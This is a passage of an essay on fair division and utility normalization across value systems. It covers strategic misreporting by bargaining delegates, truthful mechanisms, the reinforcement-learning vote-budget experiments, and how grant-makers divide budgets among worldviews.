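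Range normalization cancels the effect of multiplying all of a party's utilities by a positive constant, but it doesn't stop a delegate from changing the shape of the utility function. If B's delegate claims that B has no use for less than 99% of the stock, B looks like the all-or-nothing project, which got whatever share it needed. The arbiter can't reject the claim just because it is extreme, since a party that really had such a project would report the same utilities.

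The arbiter could insist that all reports show constant or diminishing returns, but B's delegate can meet that condition by claiming that every unit is equally valuable until B has 99% of the stock and that anything more is worthless. Each unit then adds 1/0.99 to B's normalized utility and takes only 1 from A's, so she keeps giving resources to B until it has 99%. The same claim works under variance normalization.

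If A's delegate also claims to need 99%, the two demands tie. The arbiter might then toss a coin to decide which side gets its 99%. A would get half the stock on average, down from 75% when both delegates were honest.

Under the Borda count, a much smaller lie is enough. Suppose the options are the 101 divisions that give B a whole-number percentage of the stock. With equal weights and honest rankings, they all tie. If B's delegate claims that B likes 99% best and 100% second best, the division that gives B 99% wins with a score of 2, while the one that gives B everything scores −2 and the rest score 0.

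A party can also gain by concealing how much it dislikes an option. When the options included a monument that A rated at 0 and B at −9, range normalization left B with 0.25% of the stock. If B's delegate claims that the monument is no worse for B than getting nothing, B's range shrinks from 10 to 1, each unit of its utility counts ten times as much, and its share returns to 25%. The same lie helps B under the Nash rule if the arbiter measures each side's gains from its worst outcome and the monument is B's worst outcome.

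If a delegate conceals his party's fear of an outcome and the arbiter believes him, the arbiter may choose that outcome. Suppose A has 51% of the weight and values the monument twice as much as the whole stock. If B's delegate is honest, B gets about 0.9% of the stock and nobody builds the monument. If the delegate conceals B's fear of the monument, the arbiter builds it, because it scores 0.51 and the best division of the stock scores 0.49.

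Variance normalization may resist lying better when the parties know little about one another. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt showed this "in a certain sense", but adds that he didn't fully understand the point. The standard problem doesn't meet this condition, because B's delegate knows exactly what A wants.

### Misreported attitudes to risk

The Nash rule is less vulnerable to lying. Multiplying B's reported utilities by a constant doesn't change the division, but B's delegate can still win B a larger share by hiding its diminishing returns. B gets a third of the stock if the delegate reports honestly and half if he claims that B's utility is linear, which raises B's true utility from 0.58 to 0.71.

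If the arbiter can use lotteries, claiming to have no use for less than 99% of the stock leaves B worse off under the Nash rule. If B gets its 99% with probability p, and A gets everything otherwise, A's expected gain is 1 − 0.99p. The product p·(1 − 0.99p) is highest when p is about 50.5%. A 50.5% chance of 99% of the stock is actually worth 0.50 to B, less than the 0.58 it would get from a third of the stock for certain. Without lotteries, every division that gives B less than 99% has a product of zero, so the lie gets B its 99%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count the Nash rule's use of lotteries against it, but here the lotteries protect A.

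Suppose the arbiter knows how each party ranks the possible shares and accepts only reports with constant or diminishing returns. Under the Nash rule, each party then does best to report returns that diminish as little as its ranking allows, whatever the other party reports. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, credits this result to Kannai's 1977 work and to Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. When there is a single good to divide, both parties report linear utilities and each gets half.

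When parties with unequal weights all report linear utilities, the Nash rule gives each a share equal to its weight. Lloyd's ownership proposal gives the same shares without using reported utilities. Lying under the Nash rule therefore wastes none of a single stock, but it stops diminishing returns from affecting the shares, which some people will consider an improvement.

Parties dividing several goods can also lie about which goods they prefer, so no single report is always best. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) models this as a game in which two parties choose which utility functions to report. The reports are in equilibrium when neither party could do better by changing only its own. According to Kıbrıs's summary, a large class of bargaining rules has equilibria in which both parties report linear utilities. In these equilibria, they end up with roughly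 what they would have if each had started with half of every good and then traded at market prices.

Kıbrıs extends the result to more than two parties, provided each prefers having some of every good to having none of one. A party that cares only about the Milky Way doesn't meet this condition. He also notes that a planner could aim for these market outcomes by accepting only linear reports. Without that restriction, lying about several goods can lead to a division that leaves everyone worse off than some alternative.

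### Honesty at the price of waste

Suppose two parties of equal weight are dividing a nearby region of space and a distant one. The first party values the nearby region at 90 and the distant one at 10, while the second values them the other way around. Both have linear utilities. Under the Nash rule, each party gets its preferred region, which it values at 90.

The first party could do better by pretending to share some of its rival's preference for the distant region. If it claims to value the nearby region at 20 and the distant one at 80, the Nash rule gives it all of the nearby region and 37.5% of the distant one. This share is worth 93.75 by the first party's true values, and the value of the second party's share falls to 56.25.

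The *partial allocation mechanism* removes the incentive to do this. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, designed it for cases where nobody can use money to reward honesty. The arbiter first calculates the division under the Nash rule. Then, for each party, she calculates what the others would have got if that party had been absent. With equal weights, the party keeps the following fraction of its bundle:

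(product of the others' utilities with the party present) / (product of the others' utilities with the party absent)

In the example, the second party would have both regions, worth 100, if the first party were absent. With the first party present, the second party has 90, so the first party keeps 90% of the nearby region and the arbiter leaves the rest unused.

| Rule | First party's true value | Second party's true value |
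|---|---|---|
| Even split of both regions | 50 | 50 |
| Nash rule, both honest | 90 | 90 |
| Nash rule, first party lies | 93.75 | 56.25 |
| Partial allocation, both honest | 81 | 81 |
| Partial allocation, first party lies | 52.7 | 28.1 |

Honesty is always a party's best strategy under this mechanism. A party ends up with its true utility from its Nash bundle multiplied by the fraction it keeps. The denominator of that fraction doesn't depend on the party's own report, so the party wants the arbiter to maximize the party's true utility times the product of the others' reported utilities. The arbiter does this under the Nash rule if the party tells the truth.

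Cole and colleagues prove that each party gets at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the utility it would have had under the Nash rule with honest reports, however many parties there are. They also show that no truthful mechanism can guarantee each of n parties more than (n + 1)/(2n) of that utility. This limit is 75% for two parties and falls toward 50% as the number of parties grows.

For two parties of equal weight, the mechanism guarantees each at least half of its utility under the Nash rule. An even split guarantees the same and wastes nothing. With a single stock and linear utilities, the mechanism is clearly worse than an even split, because each party gets half the stock under the Nash rule and then keeps only half of that. The mechanism is more useful when there are many parties or their tastes differ. With ten parties of equal weight, it guarantees each about 39% of its utility under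 the Nash rule, while an even split guarantees only 10%.

A second mechanism from the same paper wastes less when many parties compete for a few items. The motivating example is Czechoslovakia's privatization in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. If each party had one unit of artificial money and every item's market price were at least ten units, each party would be guaranteed at least about 91% of the utility it would get under the Nash rule.

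The partial allocation mechanism depends on three conditions that may fail when the resources are galaxies. First, a fraction of a bundle must provide a predictable fraction of the whole bundle's value, which rules out a project that needs 99% of the stock. Second, each party must care only about its own bundle. A party that values untouched nature would welcome unused resources, so the waste would not discourage it from lying. Third, the arbiter must leave the unused resources undivided permanently. If the parties expect to divide them later, the penalty for lying shrinks. Cole and colleagues also have the mechanism set the weights, because the parties can't be trusted to report them.

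The arbiter may waste less under a weaker standard of honesty, which requires only that honesty be each party's best policy on average, given what that party believes about the others. *Getting More by Knowing Less* (Gkatzelis, Psomas and colleagues, 2023) studies fair division under this standard. The standard depends on the parties being unsure about one another, which is hard to arrange for well-known rivals.

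### Past sacrifices and early commitments

The arbiter could look at what parties have given up for their values instead of relying on what they say. A camp that has long spent half its income on a cause is probably not inventing its concern. But this evidence only shows how much the camp values the cause relative to other uses for its money, not how its concern compares with another camp's. It also favors old causes over new ones. Once parties know that the arbiter rewards sacrifices, they have a reason to make wasteful ones for show.

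Another defense is to collect the reports before anyone knows what there will be to divide. Suppose B's delegate must commit to one utility function and claims that B has no use for less than 99% of the stock. If B can later use at most half the stock, his report makes every available division equally worthless to B, and A gets everything, whereas an honest report would have protected B. But early commitment also prevents the arbiter from taking account of anything the parties learn later. And it does little to stop a delegate from falsely claiming linear utility under the Nash rule, since that lie helps his side whatever the size of the stock.

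### Vote budgets and what learning agents did with them

The arbiter could also give each party a fixed budget of votes to spread over many decisions. A party that exaggerates its interest in one decision then has fewer votes for the others. In 2020, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tested this idea in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, using software agents that learned by trial and error to vote on behalf of moral theories.

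In their "Nash voting", each theory has its own agent with a fixed budget. Agents can vote for or against every available action, and larger votes use more of the budget. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and carries out the action with the highest total. The method is named after *Nash equilibrium*, the standard term for the kind of equilibrium in Sobel's game, and is different from the Nash rule.

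The first test was a simple grid version of the trolley problem. A switch could divert the trolley away from one to ten people and toward a single bystander. A utilitarian agent counted the people harmed, while a deontological agent objected only to harm that the switch caused. The theory with more credence won no matter how many people were on the track, because each agent spent its whole budget on its preferred action.

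When the agents had one budget for two such choices and didn't know how many people the second would involve, they sometimes saved votes if the first had low stakes. Budgets are therefore useful only over a series of decisions, because an arbiter who divides everything at once gives nobody a reason to save votes.

A second test added a compromise. The table shows how the theories rated the three actions, where X is the number of people on the main track.

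| Action | Utilitarian rating | Deontological rating |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley toward two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is close to the best outcome on both theories, but Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor glitches, because the theory with slightly more credence could always force through its favorite. In a version where each agent trained without knowing which of three sets of preferences its opponent would have, the agents occasionally reached this compromise. This is some evidence for settling rules before parties know whom they will face, although the effect was unstable.

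Ecoffet and Lehman also tested "variance voting", in which the program applies variance normalization to the theories' true preferences, so agents cannot misreport them. Its decisions varied with the number of people at risk, and it often chose the compromise. However, adding a "doomsday" action that both theories rated very low changed many decisions, even though the program never chose that action. The addition reduced the influence of the utilitarian theory, which gave the action the lowest rating, much as the rat research reduced the influence of the all-sentient view in Abdullah's choice. It did not affect Nash voting.

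A vote budget produces variance normalization when agents cannot misrepresent their theories' preferences. Suppose an agent has to vote in proportion to its theory's true preferences and can choose only how strongly. If each vote uses an amount of the budget equal to its square and the sequence of situations is fixed, the strongest votes the budget allows are the theory's utilities divided by their standard deviation.

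Budgets can also let a party cheat by splitting into factions. Suppose each party's budget equals its weight, and casting a vote uses up the square of the vote's size. A party with 60% of the weight can cast a vote of √0.6, or 0.77, against 0.63 for a party with 40%. If the smaller party splits into two factions with 20% each, they can cast 0.45 apiece, for a total of 0.89, and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterward. They also suggest, but didn't test, that an agent might create high-stakes situations for its rival to use up the rival's budget.

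These experiments were small, with a few grid worlds, two theories at a time and one training run per version. When Nash voting did not converge, the researchers chose the result that looked to them most like an equilibrium.

Later research on moral uncertainty in machines often does not address tactical voting. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combines models based on different ethical theories and discusses maximizing expected choice-worthiness as a way to decide between them. Szabo et al. and Moore et al. cite the 2020 experiments, but they study how to combine ratings that the decision-maker already has, not how to get honest ratings from rivals.

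## Whether any normalization is more than a convention

Amartya Sen in 1970 and Sepielli in 2013 both objected to range normalization because other scales seem just as fair. Sen wrote that these scales have "comparable symmetry", in a passage quoted in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Each applies one formula to every value system, so an arbiter can't justify choosing one just by pointing out that it treats everyone alike.

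Sen's and Sepielli's charge doesn't depend on their own examples, mean-min and max-mean, which are easy to dismiss because both give exactly opposite views different units. The arbiter in the standard problem could instead rank all the divisions from worst to best for each system and equalize the gap between two points equally far from the ends, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Any rule of this kind gives exactly opposite views the same unit.

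| Gap that the arbiter equalizes | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | 75% | 25% |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 60% | 40% |
| 25th to 75th percentile | 53% | 47% |
| 49th to 51st percentile | 50% | 50% |

She can give A any share between a half and three quarters by narrowing the gap, and every version is as symmetrical as range normalization.

### What each proof assumes

The strongest argument that a normalization can be more than a convention is that a few acceptable principles leave only one possible rule. Several proofs are meant to show this, but they arrive at different rules.

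| Principle | Rule it selects | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distance from indifference | Median deviation, variance or range | A way to measure distance, and equal weight on every option |
| Equal chance of changing the outcome | Mean difference | Probabilities for the choices ahead, and ignorance about the rivals |
| Equal expected gain from added weight | Variance | The same, with gains measured on the scale under test |
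| The relative-utilitarian axioms | Range | Exchange rates that ignore changes in redundant options, and symmetry between people |
| Nash's conditions | Nash rule | Units that carry no information, and a baseline |

The choice of normalization depends mostly on the assumptions in the last column. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that choosing among the three main measures of distance may be a matter of "mathematical taste". Their proofs about voting power also assume a probability distribution over theories that someone has already put on a common scale.

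Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make a similar point in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that choosing how a machine combines people's moral judgments is a moral decision, even if it looks technical.

The proofs are still useful, because premises are easier to argue about than formulas. Someone who favors range normalization has to defend ignoring everything between the best and the worst option, and someone who favors variance normalization has to explain how much each option should count. So there can be reasons for choosing one rule over another, even if no proof shows that a single rule is correct.

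### Could the losing side accept the premises?

In the standard problem, B does better if the arbiter measures distance by adding up all the differences (41%), and A does better if she looks only at the largest difference (75%). Neither system's values have any bearing on how to measure the distance between two sets of ratings, and each system would prefer the measure under which it does better.

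A fairer test of a premise is whether an observer with nothing at stake would recognize a complaint from the losing system's adherents. Requiring that no system lose from the premise would be too strict, because when two systems compete for the same resources, every rule leaves one of them worse off than another rule would.

Two premises do well on this test. The first is that rewriting a system's utilities in another unit should change nothing. The main exception is a system that shares a unit with its rival and has more at stake, such as the all-sentient view against the humans-only view. The second is that mirror-image views should get the same unit. This disadvantages only views that a lopsided rule would have favored, and their supporters would have to explain why avoiding a rare disaster should count for more than achieving a rare triumph, or the reverse.

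The other premises are harder to defend. Under variance normalization, A's delegate could reasonably ask why the arbiter counts all divisions equally, since this gives so much power to a project that few divisions satisfy. Under range normalization, a utilitarian could complain that a rule against lying gets its power from extreme outcomes that nobody expects to face. A party whose rivals are well known could object to a proof that assumes ignorance about them.

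The two premises that do well are too weak to settle the matter, because all the percentile rules in the first table satisfy both.

### Two conclusions from one project

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong writes that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because his project with three collaborators found no clearly best normalization. But the collaborators end their own paper by calling variance normalization the "uniquely best" statistical method.

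Armstrong and his collaborators reached different conclusions partly because they applied different tests. Armstrong checked whether irrelevant changes to the list of options affect the scale, while his collaborators checked whether theories with equal credence get equal influence.

The case for variance is also weaker than the paper's last line suggests. The introduction calls the conclusion tentative, and the paper compares only statistical methods, so it doesn't show that variance normalization is better than a bargaining rule. The paper favors variance partly because it is the only method supported by both of the paper's formal arguments. But range normalization also has two arguments in its favor, the largest-difference version of equal distance and Dhillon and Mertens's proof from axioms, so variance has more support only if we leave out that proof.

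Armstrong's more pessimistic account therefore seems closer to the truth.

### Can anyone be unfair to a theory?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise an obvious objection to defending equal influence as a requirement of fairness, which is that we can't be unfair to a theory in the way we can to a person. Someone who says she has been unfair to Kantianism might mean that she gave it too little credence, but she doesn't wrong it when it is outweighed in a calculation. If little is at stake in a choice according to some theory, that theory should presumably have little influence on the choice.

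They want equal say partly for fairness and partly because they want a rule for acting under uncertainty that doesn't favor some theories from the start. Whichever theory someone is very confident in, the rule should not generally recommend actions that are very bad according to that theory. Scaling total and average utilitarianism to match in a one-person world violates this requirement. But the requirement is weaker than equal influence, because scoring each option at its median rating also satisfies it.

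One reply to the objection is that normalizing prevents fanaticism. Preventing fanaticism is a reason to limit a theory's influence, but not to make all theories equally influential. An arbiter can leave the all-sentient view's unit unchanged and still stop a theory with one-in-a-million credence from forbidding nearly every lie. Normalizing can also create fanaticism, as when range normalization stopped Sophie from lying to save her family.

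The other, stronger reply is that normalizing can help when theories have no common unit. In that case, nobody can say that less is at stake on one theory than on another. Within a single theory, a small lie still matters less than a murder, and a scale that covers every decision preserves that difference. The objection therefore holds against rescaling for each choice and against rescaling theories that share a unit, but not against normalization in general. Still, the lack of a common unit doesn't force anyone to normalize, since bargaining rules don't need one.

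The objection is much weaker when the claimants are people. Someone who wants only a modest shrine has a claim on shared resources, and an arbiter could wrong him by giving him nothing because little is at stake on his view. But fairness between people doesn't determine which scale to use either. An example is the case with 20 billion galaxies, where A's utility is linear and B is soon satisfied.

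| Idea of fairness | B's galaxies |
|---|---|
| Equal resources | 10 billion |
| Equal influence, measured by variance | 29 million |
| Equal fractions of the most each could gain | 141,000 |

People can also make a convention binding by agreeing to it, as they do with which side of the road to drive on. Most drivers don't care which side it is as long as everyone uses the same one, but A and B would care a great deal which of these rules they adopted.

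### Spreading credence over the rules

An arbiter who is unsure which normalization is right could divide her credence among several and take an average, as MacAskill and colleagues suggested for Doug, who was unsure which anchor to use. To do this, she needs a common scale for the normalizations themselves.

Suppose she has equal credence in range and variance as rules for dividing the 20 billion galaxies. Variance gives B's utilities about 41,000 times as much weight relative to A's as range does. B gets about 20 million galaxies if she keeps A's unit the same under both rules and averages B's, but about 200,000 galaxies if she keeps B's unit the same and averages A's. This is the two-envelopes problem again, with normalizations in place of moral theories. She could look for a further rule to settle it, but she might be unsure about that rule too.

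She could instead average the two divisions, which would give B about 14 million galaxies. This requires no common scale but ignores how much each side values the galaxies. When there are several kinds of goods to divide, averaging two efficient divisions can also leave every party worse off than some other division would.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested dividing some resources among the theories now under a rough arrangement and postponing most of the negotiation until people better understood how to combine values. This makes sense if waiting does little harm and the first division is small. However, once the parties hold resources, they have a status quo to defend, and the rough arrangement could become the baseline for the later negotiation.

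### Agreeing before anyone knows whom the rule favors

The parties could also choose a rule before they know whom it will benefit. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky uses this idea to explain why a wealthy donor should support several causes. He imagines people with incommensurable values negotiating before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the others will put some money into each person's most important cause.

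Karnofsky estimates that for some causes, ten times as much money does only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten people will receive a fortune, and each is equally likely to get it. By each person's own standard, spending the whole fortune on her cause does 2 units of good, and spending a tenth of it does 1 unit. If the recipient keeps it all, each person's expected gain is 0.2 units. If they agree to split the fortune evenly, each gets 1 unit for certain. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to share the winnings.

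The agreement works because everyone benefits by their own standard, so nobody has to compare units. But delegates choosing a normalization can disagree even before they know how much there is to divide. If they know that A's utility is linear and B's has diminishing returns, A's delegate will prefer normalizing by range and B's will prefer normalizing by variance.

Hiding from delegates which value system they represent makes them impartial, but it doesn't give them a common unit of utility. Suppose a delegate has an equal chance of representing A or B and must choose between giving A 75% of the resources and B 25%, or giving A 62.5% and B 37.5%. The first division is better for him if he represents A, and the second is better if he represents B. To decide, he has to know how A's possible loss compares with B's possible gain. If he uses range normalization to compare them, he will choose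 the division it favors, and the same is true of variance normalization.

### How grant-makers divide their budgets

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that faced this problem when dividing money among grants. In a 2018 update, it described three main worldviews. One focuses on the long-term future, one on nearer-term benefits to humans alone, and one on nearer-term benefits to both humans and animals.

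Open Philanthropy ran into the two-envelopes problem when it compared the human-centric and animal-inclusive views. Its first method gives one improved human life the same value on both views, so even 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view would probably direct a lot of money to animals. Its second method gives one improved chicken life the same value on both, so 10% credence in the human-centric view has much the same effect as certainty in that view. Open Philanthropy found the first method more intuitive, but worried that it had no clear principle for choosing between them.

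Open Philanthropy also gave a hypothetical case in which it was inclined to overrule a common scale. Suppose that chickens count for 0.5% as much as humans, and that campaigns against cages therefore do as much good per dollar as improving five years of human life. The best charities for humans usually improve one year for $500. A new grant would improve two million years of human life for $1 million, or two years per dollar. That is a thousand times better than the usual human-centered grant, but less than half as good as the chicken campaigns. Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway.

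The simplest alternative was to give each worldview an equal amount, which Open Philanthropy called "blunt and unprincipled". The result would also depend on how one counts worldviews. Open Philanthropy distinguished human-centric and animal-inclusive versions of the long-term view, but thought they could share one budget because their practical implications were so similar. Under an equal split, the long-term views would get half the money if they had separate budgets and a third if they shared one.

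Open Philanthropy planned to consider how credible each worldview was, how much was at stake on it, and what deals the worldviews might make if they were separate people. For example, the long-term view might get more money if the risk of civilization collapsing turned out to be above one threshold, and less if it was below another. Both sides might expect to gain from such a deal, but many pairs of thresholds could have this effect, and the choice of pair determines how the sides divide the gain. Open Philanthropy mentioned variance normalization and minimax relative concession as possible methods. Minimax relative concession keeps the largest proportional sacrifice as small as possible, and for two parties it amounts to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

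It adopted none of these methods. Instead, staff would write down their preferred allocations and discuss their disagreements, and the funders would make the final decision. It expected to recommend at least half of the money for the long-term future and about 10% for "straightforward charity", which helps people in need without relying on speculative reasoning. It chose the 10% figure by judgment. Less than 1% seemed clearly too little, and more than 50% seemed clearly too much if other grants could do far more good.

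The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, lists four worldviews in *Worldview Diversification* (November 2025): global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. It rejects using the value of saving a human life as a common currency, because the worldviews disagree about what kinds of things matter as well as how much. It generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and says it has no precise formula. It accepts that this will not maximize impact by any single standard.

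These documents only loosely support Kaczmarek and colleagues' claim that philanthropists already use something like proportional division to distribute billions of dollars. Credence was one of several considerations in 2018, and the 2025 statement doesn't require shares to match it. Giving more money to more credible worldviews avoids comparing their utilities, but someone still has to decide what counts as one worldview and how much credence it deserves.

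The research organization Rethink Priorities built an online tool that lets users apply different methods to their own credences. *Metanormative Methods*, its guide to the tool, warns that the results of a weighted sum "may be a mere artifact of differences in scale". It suggests judging a method partly by how well it fits the decision-maker and partly by whether its results seem right. A weighted sum may suit an individual, whose theories affect her actions only through her own decision. Bargaining describes a group more literally, because its members control some of the resources themselves.
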